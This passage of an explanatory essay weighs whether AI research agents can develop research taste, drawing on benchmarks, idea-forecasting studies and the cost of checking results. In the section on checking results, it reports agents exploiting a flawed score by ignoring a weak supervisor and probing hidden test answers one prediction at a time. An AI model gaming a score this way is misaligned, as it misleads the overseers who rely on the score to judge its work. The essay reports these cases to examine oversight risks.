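Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Models' improvement on the next-step test supports this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also supports it. The benchmark measures how much computing a model needs to reach an expert's score on a fixed research problem, so a model that needs half as much as the expert has twice the expert's "experimental taste". By this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The benchmark has only eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep them private, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

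Training on past results also helps. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models to predict which of two ideas would score higher, and these did better than much larger general models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that giving a model lessons from earlier experiments can improve its rankings more than switching to a different model. Agents produce many records of experiments, including the failures that people rarely publish.

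The opposing view is that the most important choices provide too little feedback to train on. One computer can run 48 half-hour experiments a day, but if a research direction takes two years to prove its worth, a company may see only a handful of results before the field changes. Chen and colleagues expect this problem even in their own field, because some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each test of a fix take far longer.

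Human preferences could replace the missing results, but they are noisy. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals with each other. A model trained on such preferences might learn what is fashionable. Some choices also depend on goals that no experiment can settle. A team can use a forecast to estimate how much faster a change would make its model, but it still has to decide whether it cares more about speed or reliability.

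The first view looks stronger for choosing the next experiment on a problem with a quick, trustworthy score, because each result can improve the next choice. But in the tests above, models did worse than experts at choosing which problem to work on, and nobody has yet shown that training closes that gap.

Models may not need good judgment if they can run enough experiments. Anthropic argues that agents could find, by trying many ideas, what a researcher with excellent taste would have found directly. This requires a score that reliably distinguishes successes from failures. Without one, testing more ideas mostly produces more false positives for a person to sort through.

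### Checking the results and paying for them

When an agent chooses its own experiments, someone still has to make sure the score measures the right thing. In the April project, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not foreseen either trick. An agent that uses a flawed score to decide what to try next will devote more and more of its experiments to exploiting the flaw.

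Other research has no clear score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such work could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. The risk is greatest if one model chooses the question, designs the test and judges the answer. There is a similar risk when a model writes both the code and its tests.

Checking the result of a small experiment can cost far more than running it. Kanke's experiments cost about $3 to $5 each, including the model's work in proposing them, so 1,000 would cost at most $5,000. Having an expert spend an hour on each result, at $150 an hour, would cost $150,000. If a model picked the best 100, checking would cost $15,000, but the team would need to examine some of the other 900 to find out whether the model had picked well.

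Computing is the main expense in large training runs, and a wrong choice could waste millions of dollars. Predictions that explain half the variation on small tasks are a poor basis for choosing a large run, though they might help a team choose which pilots to run first. Kanke cites a METR assessment from May 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Better choices by agents won't necessarily reduce spending. A company that makes 24 hours' worth of progress in 15 hours may use the other nine to run more experiments, which its staff would then have to check.
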